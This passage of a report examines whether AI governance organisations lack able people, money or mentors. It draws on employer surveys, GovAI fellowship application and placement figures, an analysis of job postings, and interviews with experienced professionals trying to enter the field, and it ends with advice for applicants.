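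The UK's AI Security Institute, which studies the capabilities and risks of AI, has grown much faster than the AI Office. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It can pay more than most of the civil service and hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. These may not be the only reasons for its faster growth, because it also started a year earlier, has more than twice the AI Office's budget and has no AI law to enforce. But at least two people moved from the AI Office to the institute in 2025. The AI Office's difficulties therefore seem to come partly from its pay and hiring rules, as well as from a shortage of experts.

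80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* explains that most US federal jobs require citizenship and living in Washington or spending a lot of time there. Some also require a security clearance, which can take many months, and current use of illegal drugs usually disqualifies an applicant. Many posts are partisan, so even past donations to one party can rule someone out of jobs with the other. The citizenship requirement makes it harder for foreigners to get the government experience that governance employers say they want, although many think tanks will hire them.

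### How far to trust employers' answers

The four studies that questioned employers directly are small, and only Clarke's was about governance alone:

| Study | Date | People questioned | How many worked on governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke's interviews | 2023 | A small number of people | All |
| 80,000 Hours survey | September 2025 | 38 leaders | Not published |
| MATS Research interviews | Late 2025 | 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders | A minority |
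| BlueDot conversations | Not given | 10 or more hiring managers | Not published |

The studies probably overlap too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The field is small, so some of the same people may have answered more than once, and later writers repeat earlier ones. For example, 80,000 Hours passed on Kidd's views in January 2026. Kidd also helped edit the MATS study and gave feedback on Zurek's review, which Zurek warned relied heavily on MATS and on Coefficient Giving's staff.

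Zurek found "close to zero" public information on organisations' current hiring needs in governance. Some unpublished data suggested a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), Zurek complained that important insights often stay in unpublished documents or are never written down. Zurek had been involved in AI safety for only four months, but several more experienced people commented on the review before publication.

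The published results also don't show how much employers would pay for one more manager or what they would give up to get one. The 2017 survey described earlier at least included a question about how much more good an organisation could do with twice the applicants or twice the money. BlueDot notes that the organisations it spoke to have fewer than 50 staff and cannot match the salaries at big technology companies, and 80,000 Hours warns experienced managers that they might earn more elsewhere. A lack of money to pay senior people may therefore explain at least part of the shortage.

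Employers also make the shortage worse by insisting on context. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons why they do this. Senior staff have to make decisions on behalf of the organisation's leaders, which is hard without understanding the reasons for its priorities. People work better and are happier if they believe in the mission. And newcomers take time to absorb the field's knowledge, while existing staff feel too busy to teach them.

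These reasons are sensible, but it is unclear how hard context is to acquire. Some of Clarke's interviewees thought junior people overrated context, because it is easy to learn who works on what. Several leaders in the 2025 survey thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough for talented or somewhat experienced people, except in technical research. BlueDot's introductory course takes 30 hours. If that is enough, an employer could hire an experienced manager and pay for a week of study. Employers who still refuse probably want something a course cannot provide, such as sound judgement about the field or agreement with their view of the risks.

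According to Zurek, employers filling senior operations posts often have to choose between juniors who share their aims and experienced people who do not. Many train and promote their own juniors instead of hiring outsiders. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy.

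Employers may also be looking in too few places. Zurek wrote that almost no groups outside AI safety have experience of fieldbuilding, which means recruiting, training and connecting people in a field. When a reader questioned this, Zurek agreed that such people exist but said they are hard to find, because they share no network and probably don't have "fieldbuilding" in their job titles. Another commenter countered that environmental, labour and religious movements have done this work for decades, employ tens of thousands of people to do it and have their own networks, many of them on LinkedIn. If so, a good recruiter could probably solve some of the problem.

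Most of the organisations behind these studies have something to promote. BlueDot recommends its own course as the way to gain context, MATS trains researchers and asks for donations, and 80,000 Hours offers career advice to the managers it says are scarce. They could still be right, and may have chosen this work because they saw the need. But nobody seems to have checked how well their past reports predicted hiring. When a reader asked MATS whether its 2024 study of talent needs had held up, MATS replied that it had not expressly assessed this.

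### What employers advise

The leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours advised juniors to take courses and fellowships, including those of BlueDot, MATS and GovAI, and to publish work, attend events and get to know people, especially in Washington. They thought one to three years of general policy experience was plenty for policy jobs. This could include legal work, contributing to public consultations and building relationships with people in the field. Their view is more encouraging than BlueDot's description of a policy lead, but the two probably concern jobs at different levels.

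Publishing makes sense given the mechanism MATS describes, because it lets an employer judge someone's ability without first supervising them. But it gives one applicant an advantage over others without creating more supervised places.

80,000 Hours advises people who want to work in the US government to consider fellowships, election campaigns and junior jobs at think tanks. It generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion to a senior role usually takes a long time. Degrees in law or policy help in Washington. A newcomer may need 20 to 30 informal conversations to find a suitable role.

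80,000 Hours suggests that experienced managers learn the basics of AI safety, write something public about it and apply for jobs before they feel like experts. Employers often reject people with impressive careers early in the hiring process because their applications show little knowledge of the field. Several hiring managers recommended part-time consulting, which lets candidates learn about the field while the organisation sees their work. Consulting work can be hard to find at first, but it suits people who cannot leave a job and family for a three-month fellowship. GovAI sometimes adjusts its fellowship for exceptional senior candidates, and its training team may also try out a separate programme for senior visitors.

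## What applications, fellowships and job postings show

Employers say suitable people are hard to find, but the number of people trying to enter AI governance has grown fast. GovAI received 9,700 applications for its three-month fellowship in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024*, applications had already grown more than a hundredfold in three years, which implies fewer than 100 at the start.

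### GovAI's rapid growth

GovAI increased the number of places even faster than applications grew. The 2024 figures below for fellows and spending are calculated from the growth rates it reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 9,700 | 18,000 | +86% |
| Fellows | 36 | 81 | +125% |
| Fellows per 100 applications | 0.37 | 0.45 | +21% |
| Spending | About $6 million | $11.9 million | Almost +100% |
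| Full-time staff at end of year | About 30 | 40 | About +33% |

About 0.45% of applications therefore succeeded in 2025, slightly more than the year before. These figures are rough. GovAI gives the number of fellows as 74 in the director's letter of its 2025 report and 81 in the chapter on talent, and does not explain the difference. With 74 fellows, the rate would be 0.41%, still higher than in 2024. Fellows who started in January 2025 presumably applied in 2024, so each year's applications and fellows do not match exactly. Some people may also have applied more than once.

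GovAI's growth suggests that an organisation with enough money and staff can add supervised places quickly. It ran three cohorts instead of two, started a fellowship in Washington and expanded its training team to four people. It planned to take around 100 fellows in 2026, but by that autumn it described cohorts of 60 to 70 twice a year, or 120 to 140 a year. It still accepted only about 0.5% of applicants, which implies roughly 25,000 applications a year. The spending figures do not show the cost of an extra place, because they also cover a new London office and a larger research team.

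It is less clear whether supervisors now give each fellow less attention. GovAI had about 18 fellows at a time in 2024 and about 27 in 2025. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 during 2025, so it had about 1.6 fellows per researcher at the end of both years. With 65 fellows at a time, GovAI would need about 40 researchers to keep that ratio, but it planned to have at most 26 by the end of 2026.

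This ratio is only a crude guide to supervisors' workload. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, each fellow's supervisor comes from GovAI's team or its wider network, and fellows who do not do research may not need a researcher to supervise them. If GovAI borrows more supervisors from other organisations, its fellowship can grow, but those organisations lose some of their senior staff's time.

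GovAI does not publish how many applicants were good enough, but a lack of able applicants would limit the fellowship only if their share were tiny. If one application in 100 came from a suitable person, there would have been 180 suitable applications for 81 places in 2025. In its advertisement for a talent programme manager, GovAI also says it currently turns away promising candidates, though some of them may need more experience first.

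### Other fellowships and what happens to fellows

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships in the AI safety community that prepare people for governance work, and guessed that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds each year. Most of the fellowships received plenty of applications, but at least a few could not fill all their places.

If those places had money and supervisors, the programmes either had too few good applicants or failed to recognise them. Zurek thought that programmes might struggle to find people who meet the basic requirements, and that they probably also miss many good applicants. Staff who receive thousands of applications have little time to read each one, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well.

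About 60% of GovAI's fellows are in a longer-term AI governance role a year after they finish. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields, including other parts of AI safety. This is a good result for a three-month programme, but people chosen over hundreds of other applicants might have found such jobs anyway. The figure also covers only people who finished at least a year earlier, when GovAI trained far fewer fellows. The percentage could fall if the number of fellows grows faster than the number of jobs.

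For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Chris Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including 118 from GovAI. The programmes cover technical safety and journalism as well as governance. About 80% of former fellows seemed to be working in AI safety. Clay made this estimate quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and people who leave the field may be less likely to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay also estimated that around 30 worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

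A firmer finding is that 11% of the 647 fellows (10% of GovAI's) did another fellowship afterwards. One reader thought this was fine, since some people need six months to change careers instead of three. But second fellowships take up places that newcomers could have had, and some people may do them because they cannot find a job.

### What employers advertise for

Zurek also analysed 3,654 postings for AI safety and security jobs that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board labels each posting with one or more main skills. The research label was on 43% of postings and the policy label was on 24%. Nearly half of the policy postings were also labelled research.

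The analysis has no separate category for policy organisations. The closest are public institutions and nonprofits, although many of the nonprofits do technical work:

| Type of job | Postings | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Leadership roles at all employers | 349 | Management 52%, operations 36%, policy 34%, strategy 27% |

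The UK's AI Security Institute posted 215 of the 386 public-sector jobs. Among the rest, policy appears in 75% and software engineering in only 12%. Someone who wants a government policy job therefore has less reason to learn programming than the table suggests.

Only 9% of leadership postings listed research as a main skill. Zurek concluded that turning researchers into leaders is probably not the best way to fill these jobs. That seems reasonable, although a leader may need to understand research even if the posting doesn't list it as a main skill.

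Job postings are a poor measure of demand. Employers fill many jobs without advertising them, especially senior ones. One posting can be for several hires, and employers sometimes advertise the same job more than once. 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it thinks could do a lot of good. The biggest problem is that a job that stays empty for a year counts the same as one an employer fills in a week. So research could be the most common skill in nonprofits' postings even if managers are much harder to find.

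### Why experienced people struggle to enter

Another set of interviews in 2026, covering AI safety as a whole, included 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. One professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the 18 professionals felt they could no longer keep trying.

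The employers' accounts were mixed. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready for the next stage. But another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did very well.

The interviewers found most of the professionals through an earlier article about the same problem, so the sample probably overrepresents people who had trouble. Still, some of the obstacles they described have little to do with ability. For example, several employers asked more about candidates' involvement in the AI safety community than about their professional skills. A reader who had spent over 20 years in public health, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former government employees are too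 rigid for AI safety. If governance employers share this prejudice, they are turning away people with the government experience they say they lack.

Clay argued in 2025 that entry programmes contribute to the problem by focusing on researchers. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety, including governance, but only three were for people who did not want to do research. Someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might make an outstanding advocate but never get the chance. Employers may also see a former research fellow as more committed than an outsider who has spent years managing people.

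A reader with a lot of hiring experience objected that a technical person can learn to manage people, but a manager can't learn enough technical knowledge to set priorities. The reader added that a lot of effort already goes into training people for policy. The first objection is convincing for technical teams but less so for governance, where leaders may need to understand government more than machine learning. There are also more options now. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* welcomes people experienced in areas such as communications, advocacy and fundraising, as well as researchers who want to change direction.

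*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) notes that a fellowship can still mean a large pay cut for mid-career people, with no guarantee of work afterwards. The article recommends choosing people by their track record, inviting them to a short workshop and then paying for their move into the field. Organisers recently tried the first two steps with champion debaters. One commenter replied that some difficulty is useful because it selects for commitment, but accepted that family responsibilities can stop committed people too.

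Some programmes partly address this. IAPS pays senior fellows $24,000 for three months and lets them work remotely after a two-week opening event in Washington.

### How to tell the shortages apart

A low acceptance rate cannot identify the shortage, because a lack of able people, money or mentors could each cause one. It could also fall simply because applying gets easier, and recruiters say AI tools now help people send many polished applications. The same uncertainty applies to the 1,500 people who applied to Coefficient Giving. Other figures would be more informative:

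| Main shortage | Why most applicants fail | Vacancies | Supervisors | Applicants who narrowly miss a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able people | Few meet the bar | Stay open for months, even at higher pay | Have spare time | Struggle in similar work |
| Money | Many meet the bar, but employers can pay only a few | Fill quickly once there is money | Have spare time | Do well if someone else pays them |
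| Mentors | Many meet the bar, but staff can train only a few | Senior posts stay open and juniors cannot use the spare money | Have no spare time | Do well if someone else trains them |

These patterns can overlap, since low pay can also keep a senior post open. To separate the causes, employers would need to publish how long each post stayed open, what it paid and whether raising the pay brought in better candidates. MATS attributes selective hiring to a lack of senior supervisors. Counting how many juniors each supervisor has, and how many they could take on, would help test this.

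The most useful new evidence would come from comparing applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship with those who narrowly got one. If selection is partly luck, the two groups should be similar. A programme could follow both for a year or two and compare their jobs and the quality of their work. If the rejected applicants did good governance work elsewhere, lack of ability would be a poor explanation for their rejection. Any advantage for the fellows would give an estimate of how much the fellowship helped.

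In 2025 GovAI built its first full database of former fellows' careers. Adding the applicants who came closest to getting in would probably take little work, although a clear comparison with the fellows might require several cohorts.

### What the odds mean for applicants

An acceptance rate of 0.5% is an average across everyone who applies. A strong applicant might have a 5% chance, while many others have almost none. If an application takes four hours, an applicant with a 0.5% chance would spend an average of 800 hours per place won, and one with a 5% chance would spend 80.

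Applying to several programmes helps, but less than it might seem. Ten applications with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance of at least one offer if the results were independent. The real chance is probably lower, because programmes look for similar things, so an applicant rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the others.

Plans that depend on winning a fellowship are therefore risky even for strong applicants, who are safer applying alongside a job, degree or project that would be worthwhile anyway. An early rejection is weak evidence about ability, because selectors spend little time on each application. Reaching a late stage is more encouraging, and some programmes tell applicants when they came close, which is a good reason to apply again.

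Someone who keeps getting rejected at the first stage should probably try something else before sending more applications. One option is a part-time course, such as GovAI's eight-week programme on US AI policy for graduate students and professionals.
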